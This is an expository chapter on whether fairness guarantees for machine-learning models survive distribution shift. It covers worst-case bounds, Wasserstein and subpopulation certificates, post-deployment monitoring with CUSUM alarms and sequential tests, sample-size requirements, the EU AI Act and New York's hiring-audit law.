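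A developer with labelled data from several sites can check whether the chosen features correspond to the same risk at each site. Agreement among those sites makes the graph more credible, but it can't rule out a different kind of change at the next one. To test the graph for a new site, the developer needs outcomes from that site.

There may also be no separating set. If the setting directly affects the outcome, no choice of features can make the two independent. A change in the base rate alone is enough to rule out a separating set, although equalized odds would still hold after such a change and the developer could correct the scores with unlabelled records.

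Compound shift can rule out both options. In the skin-condition data of Schrouff and colleagues, photographs differed between countries even for some patients with the same condition, age and sex, so the photographs are unsafe to use. Age and sex alone are a poor basis for diagnosing a rash, and they don't form a separating set either, because some conditions were more common in one country than in the other among people of the same age and sex. A developer in this position has to collect diagnoses from the new country or find a guarantee that doesn't require knowing which part of the population changed.

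## Worst-case bounds for shifts limited only in size

A developer who can't tell which part of the population will change may still be willing to say how far the population could change. The developer chooses a measure of distance between populations and sets a maximum distance, called the radius or budget. A worst-case method then bounds the largest fairness gap the model could have in any population within that radius of the training population. If the bound is below the constraint's limit, the constraint holds for all of those populations. Shifty similarly searches for the worst case over intervals of subgroup shares, but it lets only those shares vary.

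### A budget for each group

Chen and colleagues, in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, set out a general framework for this. It applies to any finished model, however the developer trained it, and has three steps:

1. Choose a distance and give each group $g$ its own budget $B_g$. If a hospital expects group B's patients to change more than group A's, it can give group B a larger budget.
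2. Consider every population in which each group stays within its budget, and let $v$ be the largest fairness gap among them.
3. Nobody can check all of these populations, so find a formula whose value is at least $v$.

The formula is simplest for demographic parity under base-rate shift. Here the distance is the change in a group's base rate, and the selection rate is a straight line in the base rate with slope $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$. For two groups,

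$$\text{new gap}\ \le\ \text{old gap}+B_A\,|\mathrm{TPR}_A-\mathrm{FPR}_A|+B_B\,|\mathrm{TPR}_B-\mathrm{FPR}_B| .$$

With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, the gap could grow by 12 points if each group's base rate can shift by up to 10 points. It grows that much only if the base rates move in opposite directions. If both rise by 10 points, the gap stays the same, but the formula still gives 12 because it ignores direction.

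More accurate models have steeper slopes, so their bounds are worse. With the same budgets, a perfect model's gap could grow by 20 points. Chen and colleagues describe this as a direct trade-off between accuracy and guarantees that fairness will transfer.

### Deriving the bound for covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the derivation uses the importance weights $w(x)$ from the previous section. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the model flags a patient with features $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. All averages below are over group $g$ in the training distribution.

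The old selection rate is $\beta=\mathbb E[h]$ and the new one is $\mathbb E[wh]$. The deployment probabilities add up to 1, so $\mathbb E[w]=1$. The change in the selection rate is therefore a covariance:

$$\mathbb E[wh]-\mathbb E[h]=\mathbb E[wh]-\mathbb E[w]\,\mathbb E[h]=\mathrm{Cov}(w,h)$$

A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. A yes-or-no variable with mean $\beta$ has variance $\beta(1-\beta)$. If the budget $B_g$ limits the variance of the weights, the selection rate can change by at most

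$$\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)\,B_g}.$$

Adding this amount for both groups to the old gap gives the bound on the new gap.

In the earlier example of covariate shift, the share of group B's patients with unusual symptoms rose from 20% to 50%. The weights were 2.5 for those patients and 0.625 for the rest, so their variance was 0.5625. The model had flagged half of the group. The formula allows that rate to change by up to $\sqrt{0.25\times0.5625}$, or 37.5 percentage points, but it actually changed by 7.5 points.

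The bound is so much larger because the developer specified only the size of the shift, so the formula has to cover every shift of that size. One such shift could make every kind of patient the model flags 1.75 times as common, and every other kind a quarter as common. The selection rate would then rise from 50% to 87.5%, an increase of exactly 37.5 points.

For equal opportunity, the framework finds a range for each group's TPR and then takes the largest difference those ranges allow. If group A's TPR could be between 75% and 85%, and group B's between 70% and 82%, the gap could be as large as 15 percentage points.

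### How quickly the bound becomes useless

This table applies the demographic parity formula to a model that selects half of each group and starts with no gap. Both groups have the same budget. The middle column shows the budget as the effective sample size from the previous section, starting from 1,000 old records.

| Budget (variance of the weights) | Effective sample size | Largest possible gap |
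|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 998 | 5 points |
| 0.01 | 990 | 10 points |
| 0.04 | 962 | 20 points |
| 0.25 | 800 | 50 points |
| 0.56 | 640 | 75 points |
| 1 | 500 | 100 points |

At a budget of 1, the bound is uninformative, because no gap can exceed 100 points. No proof could tighten it, because in one population within that budget the model selects everyone in one group and no one in the other, which is a gap of 100 points.

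A five-point limit allows only a very small shift. An increase in the share of patients with unusual symptoms from 20% to 22% in both groups would reach the maximum allowed size, although each group's selection rate would fall by only half a point.

### The bounds and state income data

Chen and colleagues compared their formulas with American Community Survey data from 2014 to 2018 on about 1.6 million people. The models used ten features to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the groups were men and women. For each pair of populations, the researchers tried a range of cutoffs for each group.

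They first tested which variables shifted most. Between states, four features differed far more than the share of high earners did, and race differed most. Within states over time, the share of high earners changed far more than any feature. They therefore used the covariate-shift bounds for shifts between states and the base-rate bound for the shift from 2014 to 2018.

For shifts over time, the base-rate bound was higher than the real increase in the demographic parity gap but of the same order of magnitude. For shifts between states, the bound for demographic parity was useful only for some cutoffs. The bound for equal opportunity did better, since it was higher than the real gap and was closest to it for accurate models.

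These results support the formulas as rough estimates. They don't establish guarantees, because the test showed which variables had changed most but didn't show that everything else about the population had stayed the same. The comparison was also retrospective, whereas a developer in 2014 would have had to guess how much each state's data would shift by 2018.

### Moving people instead of reweighting them

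Importance weights are undefined for people unlike anyone in the training data. Wasserstein distance avoids this problem by measuring the smallest average change in people's data that would turn one population into the other. If a new thermometer reads half a degree low for every patient, the distance is half a degree, even if some of the new readings never occurred in the old data. If the thermometer instead reads five degrees low for one patient in ten, the average is again half a degree. Some versions of the distance penalize large changes more heavily, and the strictest version limits how much any one person's data can change.

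In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) audit a model by checking that its fairness gap is at most $\varepsilon$ in every population within Wasserstein distance $\delta$ of the audit sample. They assume that group membership and outcomes are recorded correctly and hold both fixed, so only features can change. Every population in the audit therefore has the same group sizes and base rates as the sample. This restriction matters less for equalized odds, because a base-rate shift alone doesn't affect it, but a certificate for demographic parity can fail when base rates change.

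The calculation depends on people close to the model's decision boundary, because a small move changes a prediction only if it crosses the boundary. In the simplest version, each person can move by at most $\delta$. Suppose the TPR is 80% in both groups. In group A, 5% of ill patients are unflagged but within $\delta$ of the boundary, and in group B, 10% of ill patients are flagged but within $\delta$ of it. In the worst case, all of these patients cross, so the TPRs become 85% and 70%, a gap of 15 points. The auditor repeats the calculation with the groups swapped and keeps the larger gap.

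If the radius limits the average move, the auditor has a budget to spend:

1. Find each person's distance from the boundary.
2. List the people whose crossing would widen the gap.
3. Move those who add most to the gap for their cost, until the budget runs out.

The main experiment used squared distances and a radius of 0.01. With 1,000 records, the squared distances can total $1{,}000\times0.01^2=0.1$, enough to move ten people by 0.1 each. If all ten were among 200 ill patients in group B, its TPR would change by 5 points. If the group had only 50 ill patients, the change would be 20 points, so small groups get much looser bounds. Sorting people by their distance from the model's boundary is quick, but finding those distances for a neural network takes a numerical search using the slopes of the model's score.

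### What the Wasserstein audit guarantees

An audit sample also has sampling error. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that, with a large enough sample and with high probability,

$$\text{largest gap within }\delta\text{ of the sample}\ \ge\ \text{gap in the population it came from},$$

for every model in the family at once. This is a form of Property A, because it covers the original population and not the deployment population. To cover a shift of size $\delta$ as well, they recommend enlarging the radius to $\delta+\alpha/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the sample size. The constant $\alpha$ depends on the range and number of the model's parameters. The required sample size also depends on how far people in the true population are from the decision boundary, which an auditor can only estimate.

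The main experiment used HELOC, a dataset of applications for home equity credit. The researchers drew 1,000 records, trained a model, calculated its worst-case gap and compared this with its gap on the full dataset. In 10,000 repetitions, the worst-case gap was usually larger. But each sample came from the full dataset, so the experiment tested protection against sampling error, not against a shift.

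The bound can also rise steeply at small radii. If the audit uses squared distances and some people are right next to the boundary, the allowance for a shift grows roughly as $\delta^{2/3}$, so the auditor has to cut the radius by almost two thirds to halve the allowance.

### Dividing the population into parts

*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides people by group and outcome. For the hospital, this gives four subpopulations: the ill and the healthy in each of groups A and B. The method uses the model's average loss in each, so it works without access to the model's internals. It then searches for the mix of subpopulations with the highest overall loss.

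The search covers only populations in which both groups have the same base rate, because only in these can a model satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds together. It measures distance on the Hellinger scale, where 0 means identical populations and 1 means no overlap. If the radius is too small, the search may find no population with equal base rates, in which case it gives no certificate. For the base rates of 50% and 20% in the first section's table, the nearest population with equal base rates is about 0.11 away.

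The certificate limits the model's loss, not its fairness gap. To limit the gap, a developer needs a bound on the error rate in each subpopulation. If none of these rates can exceed 5%, the demographic parity, TPR and FPR gaps can't exceed 5 percentage points either. But when only the sizes of the subpopulations change, their error rates stay the same, so the developer already knows the TPR and FPR gaps, and the certificate adds information mainly about overall accuracy.

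Kang and colleagues tested the method on six datasets by generating 30,000 shifted populations. When only the sizes of the subpopulations changed, the certified bound was close to the worst loss they found. The bound was looser when features could change too, because the formula for changes inside a subpopulation isn't exact. It became tighter when they excluded populations in which one group greatly outnumbers the other.

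### Who chooses the radius?

The guarantee applies only to shifts within the chosen radius, and none of these methods determines what that radius should be. Chen and colleagues leave developing reasonable limits on future shifts to later research.

A hospital could set the radius by measuring how much its patients changed between earlier years and adding a margin, but a radius based on ordinary years may be far too small for an epidemic. Choosing a very large radius to be safe leads to the useless bounds in the table above.

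A developer could instead derive the radius from a theory of how people behave. Chen and colleagues consider applicants whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applicants just below the cutoff try to raise their scores, and those closer to it are more likely to succeed. If only applicants within 0.1 of the cutoff try, the variance of the weights is about 0.067. With a cutoff of 0.5, the covariate-shift formula bounds the change in the selection rate at 13 percentage points, while the theory implies a rise of 5. (The paper's printed formula omits the square root and gives 1.7 points, which is too low.) A developer who trusts such a detailed theory can calculate the new selection rate directly and doesn't need a worst-case bound.

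The size of shift that a Wasserstein radius of 0.01 allows depends on how the auditor scales each feature, for example whether age is in years or decades. The auditor also has to decide how far apart two occupations are. A developer cannot bound the effect of a compound shift by adding a base-rate bound to a covariate-shift bound because, as Chen and colleagues point out, combining them requires information about the population after the first change and before the second.

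A more practical approach may be to calculate the largest shift for which the model still meets its limit. A doctor can't judge whether 0.0025 is a reasonable variance, but may have a view on whether the share of patients with unusual symptoms could rise by more than two percentage points.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing*, train a separate model for each group, smooth these models by averaging their outputs over random changes to their parameters, and combine them into one shared model. For any person, the shared model's output is guaranteed to be close to that of the model for the person's own group. Because this guarantee holds for each individual, it holds in every population, so they don't have to choose a radius. But the separate models may select their groups at very different rates, so being close to them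 doesn't limit the gap between groups in selection rates or error rates.

### Can a narrower set of shifts avoid empty bounds?

Taturyan and colleagues argue that the usual worst-case approach is poorly suited to changes in group composition because it requires such a large radius. They measure distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical populations and has no upper limit.

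| Smaller group's share in training | Range of shares to cover in deployment | KL radius needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% to 70% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 10% to 90% | 0.37 |
| 20% | 10% to 90% | 1.15 |

A set of populations that large also includes many unrelated changes. If a model is wrong about 10% of people in each group, changing the groups' shares leaves its error rate at 10%. But within a KL radius of 0.37, the cases it gets wrong could become common enough to raise its error rate to 43%, and within a radius of 1.15, to 74%.

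Their method, STABLE, considers only changes in the groups' shares, so its guarantee gets tighter with more data instead of staying loose because of shifts that the developer wasn't worried about. This supports their claim to avoid empty bounds, but the improvement comes from a much stronger assumption, also made by Shifty, that everything within each group stays the same.

### The cost in accuracy

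Training a model to pass a fairness audit can change its accuracy, unlike auditing a finished model. Distributionally robust training minimizes the worst-case loss over all distributions within a set radius of the training data, instead of the average loss on that data. It can also limit the worst-case fairness gap. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that some model can always meet their limit without making the same prediction for everyone. This is weak reassurance, because a model that flags one patient in a thousand would qualify.

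The base-rate formula gives a sense of how much accuracy could be lost. Suppose half of each group is ill and the model has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, so its accuracy is 80%. The hospital wants the parity gap to stay within 5 points even if each base rate moves by 10 points. Starting from no gap, this requires $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$, averaged across the two groups, to fall from 0.6 to at most 0.25. Accuracy would then be at most 62.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

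Protecting against a narrower set of shifts can reduce accuracy much less. On the Adult data, Taturyan and colleagues found that STABLE and the other methods they plotted were within half a percentage point of each other in accuracy when the goal was equal opportunity. When the goal was demographic parity, STABLE lost more accuracy than the others at small fairness gaps. The researchers also tested a variant with a distributionally robust objective. On COMPAS, the variant's fairest model under demographic parity gave everyone the same prediction, and that prediction varied from run to run.

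### Does ordinary fairness training already help?

If only the protected groups' shares change, an ordinary demographic parity constraint provides some protection. Taturyan and colleagues show that a model's overall selection rate changes linearly with one group's share, with a slope equal to the parity gap. If the gap is 1 percentage point, the overall rate can't move by more than 1 percentage point, however the shares change.

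The protection was weaker in the 11 states where Taturyan and colleagues tested STABLE. Models with ordinary fairness constraints selected people at less than the target rate in states with a high proportion of white residents. The likely reason is that people within each racial group also differed between states.

Enforcing fairness can also improve or harm performance on the intended population. Maity and colleagues (2021) gave conditions for each outcome when the training data have skewed subgroups. For example, either can happen when group A makes up 90% of the training data but half of the intended population, and the constraint requires equal accuracy in both groups.

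| Model | Accuracy in group A | Accuracy in group B | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on intended population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 60% | 87% | 75% |
| Constraint, first case | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Constraint, second case | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |

In the first case, the unconstrained model fits group B poorly because the data include so few of its members, and the constraint corrects this. In the second case, the records lack information that matters for group B. The constraint improves predictions for that group by 12 points but worsens them for group A by 18. Accuracy on the training data falls in both cases, so the developer can't use it to judge whether the constraint will help. The developer needs the accuracy for each group and the groups' shares of the intended population.

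The reason for the skew matters too. Suppose group B appears to be ill less often than group A in the hospital's records. Demographic parity moves the selection rates closer to the true rates of illness if the records are missing many of group B's ill patients and the true base rates are equal, but further away if group B really is healthier. The records could look identical in both cases, so the hospital would need to find out how patients came to be included in them.

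## Checking fairness after deployment

A hospital can measure the fairness gap while the model is in use instead of relying on assumptions about its future patients. To track a gap in true positive rate, it needs each patient's prediction, group and outcome. It has the prediction immediately, but often not the group or the outcome.

### Missing outcomes and missing groups

A hospital has to wait a month to learn whether a patient returned within 30 days, and a lender may wait years for a loan to fall due. Some outcomes are never observed because of selective labels, and others change because staff acted on the prediction.

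The demographic parity gap can be measured without outcome data, but a small gap does not mean that the selection rates are reasonable. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a Fairlearn tool that sets a separate cutoff for each group. On data from Lending Club, an online lender, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The new cutoffs brought that ratio close to 1 by raising predicted defaults from under 4% of borrowers to about 40% in every income group, twice the real rate. The tool also changed the measure of accuracy it was maximizing, which may explain part of the rise. Monitoring should therefore track each group's selection rate as well as the gap.

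While outcomes are missing, some monitoring tools use indirect signals, such as which features contribute most to the predictions. This signal can miss a loss of fairness. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added random noise to the ages and races in the COMPAS records. The false positive rate rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other, so the gap widened by more than 6 points. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points in each group, and the most important features stayed largely the same. Their own tool combines several signals and raised an alert in every experiment. But every experiment included some change in the data, so the results don't show how often the tool raises false alarms.

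A check needs more patients when some patients' group membership is missing. If only 30% of patients state their group, the hospital needs more than three times as many patients, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Errors in recording group membership make gaps look smaller. Suppose the true TPRs are 80% and 75%, the groups have equally many ill patients, and the records put 10% of each group's ill patients in the wrong group. The measured rates are then 79.5% and 75.5%, so the measured gap is 4 points instead of 5.

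*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tests fairness methods with between 20% and 100% of group labels hidden. When all of them are hidden, one method that mixes data across groups becomes identical to ordinary training. The researchers used the full group labels to measure the results, which a hospital with incomplete records can't do.

### How many patients a check needs

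Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the size of an audit. For a TPR gap, with equal numbers of ill patients in each group, it reduces to

$$n^+=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[\mathrm{TPR}_A(1-\mathrm{TPR}_A)+\mathrm{TPR}_B(1-\mathrm{TPR}_B)\big]}{(\mathrm{TPR}_A-\mathrm{TPR}_B)^2},$$

where $n^+$ is the number of ill patients needed in each group. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Healthy patients don't count towards $n^+$, so dividing by the base rate gives the total number of patients with known outcomes.

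| TPRs to tell apart | Ill patients per group | All patients per group, at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 2,900 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 10,900 |
| 80% and 78% | 6,510 | 65,100 |

In the Veterans Affairs data, women had fewer than 90 cases of pneumonia per quarter, so collecting 1,090 would take more than three years. Extra data on men would reduce the number of women's cases needed, but even if the hospitals knew the men's TPR exactly, they would still need about 590 to detect a 5-point gap.

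These figures are for detecting any gap. If the constraint tolerates a gap of 5 points, the denominator becomes the square of the amount by which the gap exceeds 5 points. Showing that the gap between TPRs of 80% and 73% exceeds the limit takes about 7,000 ill patients per group.

This kind of audit also assumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, so a small audit will usually find nothing wrong. The tutorial suggests that developers auditing their own models might instead require evidence that the gap is within the limit. The Seldonian test requires this evidence before deployment.

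### What an audit can miss in small groups

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested each part of a clinical auditing tool on synthetic patients with known disparities. They generated records for 16 diseases and divided the patients by 15 characteristics, such as income, race and insurance. They estimate that detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, but their table shows 73% power at 8,000 and 88% at 12,000, so the requirement is probably nearer 10,000.

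None of their groups was that large. Half had 308 test patients or fewer, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. The equalized-odds gap between age groups (the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps) averaged 11 points but was not statistically significant for any disease. The smallest age group had about 30 ill patients, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps above 33 points. A reader who saw only "not significant" might conclude that the model treated all ages alike.

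Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap beside every result. Their estimate of that gap is rough. The average gap was below it for 12 of the 15 characteristics, yet most of those 12 still had significant gaps in many diseases. Even a rough figure would prevent the mistake about age.

Leaving out small groups can shrink the reported parity gap without any change to the model. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) describes a monitoring system that drops groups with fewer than 500 people. On the UCI Adult data, this removed two racial groups and cut the reported gap from 33 to 29 points. But including very small groups can make the gap meaningless. Narla's COMPAS test data had seven Asian defendants and one Native American. One model's parity gap was 71 points with everyone included and 19 points among groups of at least 30 people. It seems best to report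 both figures and list the groups that are too small to judge.

### A running alarm

Hospitals can also look for a gap that persists over time, even if no single month has enough patients to establish it. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The hospital divides its patients into successive windows, such as months, and measures the gap $S_t$ in each one. It then updates a running score:

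$$C_t=\max\big(0,\;C_{t-1}+S_t-r-k\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reference gap and $k$ is a small allowance for noise. The score starts at zero and grows when the gap exceeds $r+k$. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold $h$. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long run of good months doesn't delay the alarm when a problem begins.

Narla used a reference gap of 0.10, an allowance of 0.01 and an alarm threshold of 0.10. With those settings, a constant gap has these effects:

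| Gap in every window | Added to the score each time | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.14 | First window |
| 0.15 | 0.04 | Third window |
| 0.12 | 0.01 | Eleventh window |
| 0.11 or less | Nothing | Never |

The choice of reference determines what the alarm means. KAISEN uses the average gap in the first eight windows, so it detects changes but treats any initial gap as normal. Narla's fixed reference catches a model that was unfair from the start. However, a fixed reference can be unreliable with small samples, because the absolute gap is almost never zero. If two groups both have a TPR of 80% and each window has 100 ill patients per group, the measured gap will average 4.5 points by chance.

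A higher alarm threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays the real ones. Roy and colleagues simulated 48 streams of patients, each divided into windows of 1,200 patients. Halfway through each stream, the model began to miss more ill patients who were on Medicaid or uninsured. The researchers set the threshold at a multiple of the standard deviation of the gap in the first eight windows.

| Threshold | Shifts detected, out of 48 | Average delay, if detected | Average time between false alarms |
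|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1.5 windows | 10 windows |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 2.5 windows | 21 windows |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 2.9 windows | 52 windows |

For a hospital with 1,200 such patients a month, the middle setting would produce a false alarm about every 21 months and take two and a half months to detect a shift, plus the wait for outcomes. The delays include only the shifts that the monitor detected, which makes the higher thresholds look better than they are.

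Results also varied widely between populations, which the averages don't show. The 48 streams came from three simulated cohorts, with 16 diseases in each. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort and seven of the eight missed shifts from another. This second cohort had the noisiest gap at the start, so the rule gave it the highest threshold, which made real shifts even harder to detect. Three cohorts are too few to show how common this is, but the result suggests that a monitor whose threshold was tuned at one hospital may not work at another, just like the model it checks.

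### The eight-domain evaluation

Narla tested the alarm on 21 combinations of model and task. The eight tasks covered areas including lending, criminal justice, health care and education. For each combination, Narla used Fairlearn to set cutoffs for demographic parity, then simulated a shift that moved the gap between groups 60% of the way back to its size before the constraint.

| Result | Combinations | Reason |
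|---|---|---|
| Alarm within two steps of deployment | 9 | The constraint had never brought the gap below 0.10 |
| Alarm seven to eight steps into the shift | 5 | The gap met the 0.10 limit and then grew well beyond it |
| No alarm | 7 | The gap stayed below the limit or exceeded it too briefly |

The size of each shift depended on how much the constraint had reduced the gap, so a model with little initial disparity could hardly trigger the alarm. These counts describe how the monitor behaves, not how often fairness fails in practice. All five models in the second row also used the same law-school data.

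The nine immediate alarms are more informative, because they needed no simulated shift. One of these models' gaps had fallen from 0.29 to 0.19, which an auditor could record as a success even though it was still almost twice the limit. Three of the nine failures came from measurement or from how Narla had set the cutoffs. Ignoring groups of fewer than 30 people would have brought one model's gap below 0.10. The other two models were random forests, which fit their training records almost perfectly, and their cutoffs were chosen on those same records. When the cutoffs were chosen on held-out records instead, the gaps fell from 0.36 to 0.01 and from 0.25 to 0.04. The remaining six models still didn't meet the limit on the day they would have gone into use.

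### Monitors with statistical guarantees

A hospital that runs an ordinary fairness test at the 5% significance level on new patients every week has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model is perfectly fair. Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the hospital checks.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) checks a deployed model using an imaginary gambler who bets that the model is unfair. The gambler starts with $1 and places bets that would gain nothing on average if the model treated the groups equally. If the model does treat them equally, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so an auditor can declare the model unfair as soon as the gambler reaches that amount. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) gives tests designed to raise an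 alarm only when a chosen measure of harm gets worse. These tests limit the chance of a false alarm even if the population keeps drifting.

Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, extend monitors they first published in 2023. After each decision, these monitors give an interval for the current estimate of fairness. A *pointwise* guarantee means that at any given time, the interval is right with 95% probability. A *uniform* guarantee means that with 95% probability, every interval is right, including all future ones. A hospital that checks constantly and acts on the worst reading needs the uniform version. In the simplest case, where one group's rate never changes, formulas from Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give these margins:

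| People observed | Pointwise margin | Uniform margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 9.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |

Like the original fairness guarantee, these margins assume that the population doesn't change. Suppose group B's TPR is 80% for 9,000 ill patients and then drops to 65% for the next 1,000. The average over all 10,000 is 78.5%, so the uniform interval runs from 75.4% to 81.6%. The monitor would wrongly exclude the current rate of 65% with high confidence.

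Henzinger and colleagues allow some change by modelling the system as a Markov chain, in which the chance of the next event depends only on the current state. For example, a clinic might switch between a flu season and a quiet season. Each season can have different rates, but the rates within a season and the chances of switching must stay fixed. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) first covered the case where the monitor can't observe the season. The monitor then also needs an upper limit on how long the system takes to settle into its long-run pattern, and the margin grows with the square root of that limit. If settling takes up to 100 steps, the pointwise margin is about 30 times as wide as in the table.

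Cano and colleagues explain why no monitor can work for every kind of change. A coin might always land tails until some unknown toss and then always land heads. An observer who has seen only tails, however many, can't tell whether the long-run average will be all tails or all heads. The paper also describes a monitor that can follow a changing rate, but its user must know exactly how much each outcome changes the next rate. A lender, for example, would have to know how far each repaid loan raises the group's future repayment rate.

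Some sequential tests have guarantees that don't cover population change. The auditor in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) sends records to a deployed model and stops once there is enough evidence for a verdict. The experiments use a fixed set of records, so they test how quickly an auditor can judge the model on one population. To detect a shift, the auditor would have to keep adding recent records.

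### After an alarm

An alarm shows that the measured gap has grown, but not why. Davis and colleagues note in their 2022 commentary that the cause may be a technical error, such as a change in how the hospital's system codes its data. In that case, correcting the data may be enough.

If the patients have changed, the quickest response is to move a cutoff. When group B's TPR has fallen, a lower cutoff for that group will catch more of its ill patients but also flag more of its healthy ones. The hospital needs recent outcomes to choose the new cutoff. With 90 ill patients, an estimated TPR near 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the new cutoff could easily create another gap.

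In KAISEN's synthetic data, choosing separate cutoffs by insurance status reduced the equalized-odds gap in all 48 runs, from 51 to 22 points on average. Recalibrating the risk scores within each group usually made them more accurate, but it narrowed the gap in only 19 runs and widened it in 28. A hospital therefore can't count on recalibration to close a gap in error rates. Retraining can correct for changes that new cutoffs can't, such as a symptom becoming less informative, but it requires more data. In the Veterans Affairs study, updating the models narrowed some gaps and widened others.

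Software can also correct decisions one at a time. Cano and colleagues describe "enforcers" that override a decision when the group averages are likely to miss a target by a set date. This controls selection rates without waiting for outcomes. But a lender's decision could then depend on how many loans it had already made that month, so it might approve one applicant and reject an identical one.

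Davis and colleagues point out that licences can prohibit hospitals from recalibrating or retraining a model they have bought, and that hospitals have had to switch off proprietary tools because of drift. They also found no accepted guidance on when a change in fairness justifies pausing a model. That decision depends on what would replace the model, as Amsterdam's return to caseworkers showed. Small hospitals may have too few patients to detect a problem, and Davis and colleagues suggest that they could pool their data. Pooling works only if the same problem affects most of the hospitals, since a gap at one could disappear in the average.

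### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 10 requires the data used to develop such a system to reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where it will be used. Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale. In 2026, lawmakers postponed these requirements.

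Article 72 requires continuous monitoring, so a provider could detect a shift soon after it happens, depending on its monitoring plan. The Act doesn't prescribe a fairness criterion, a sample size or an alarm threshold, so a provider could track overall accuracy closely and still miss a growing gap between groups.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 allows an employer to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates, or rates of above-median scores, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require the tool to achieve a particular result.

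The city's rules normally require data from real use of the tool, and these data may come from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data. Auditors may use test data if there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, and they may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

A yearly audit can miss a shift that begins soon after it, and the next audit may understate the problem by averaging results over the whole year. If a tool selects men and women equally for nine months and then develops a 12-point gap, the gap for the year will be about 3 points. Pooling data from several employers can dilute it further. The audit also doesn't check whether the people selected were suitable for the job, so it can't detect a concept shift that leaves selection rates unchanged.

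## What a statistical safety guarantee can promise in deployment

The hospital's certificate limited how many healthy patients a model flagged. Developers make similar promises about other harms, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice or a software agent paying a fraudster. The promise is that, with 95% confidence, the rate of harm is below a stated limit. These promises assume that the system will meet the same population in use as in testing.

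### How far a rate can move

The total variation distance between two populations is the smallest share of people someone would have to replace in one population to obtain the other.

Suppose a system harms 50 of 1,000 people, or 5%, and the deployment population is at a distance of 0.10 from the training population. Replacing 100 of the 1,000 people would then turn the old population into the new one. At worst, the system had harmed none of the 100 who leave and harms all 100 who arrive. It now harms 150 people, or 15%. For any event $E$ and a distance of $\varepsilon$,

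$$P_{\text{deploy}}(E)\ \le\ P_{\text{train}}(E)+\varepsilon .$$

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) states a well-known general version, in which the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 also changes by at most $\varepsilon$. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a developer has certified a rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the rate in deployment is at most 15% at the same confidence level.

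A developer who wants to promise a harm rate of at most 5% in deployment has to certify a lower rate beforehand. The last column gives the number of independent tests needed to certify that lower rate at 95% confidence if the system causes no harm in any of them.

| Distance to allow for | Rate to certify before deployment | Harmless tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 59 |
| 0.02 | 3% | 99 |
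| 0.04 | 1% | 299 |
| 0.05 or more | 0% | No number is enough |

The allowance is added to the rate of harm, so it matters most for rare harms. If a harm must occur in fewer than one in a million uses, this inequality is useful only when the distance between the test and deployment data is also below one in a million, and no developer could defend that claim about next year's users. The result is better if we assume instead that no kind of situation becomes more than twice as common as it was in testing, because the rate of harm can then at most double, from one in a million to two in a million. But that assumption fails as soon as users make a kind of request that never came up in testing.

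The distance also has to include people's outcomes, unless the harm depends only on their features. In the earlier screening example, the features of group B's patients didn't change, so comparing features alone would have given a distance of zero. But doctors had changed the recorded diagnosis of 120 patients in 1,000, so the full distance was 0.12, and the true positive rate fell by 15 points.

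### Small groups

A guarantee about an average is weaker for each group within it, even when the data don't shift. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the overall rate of harm is at most $\alpha$, the rate in a group with share $p$ can be as high as $\alpha/p$, because all the harm may fall on that group.

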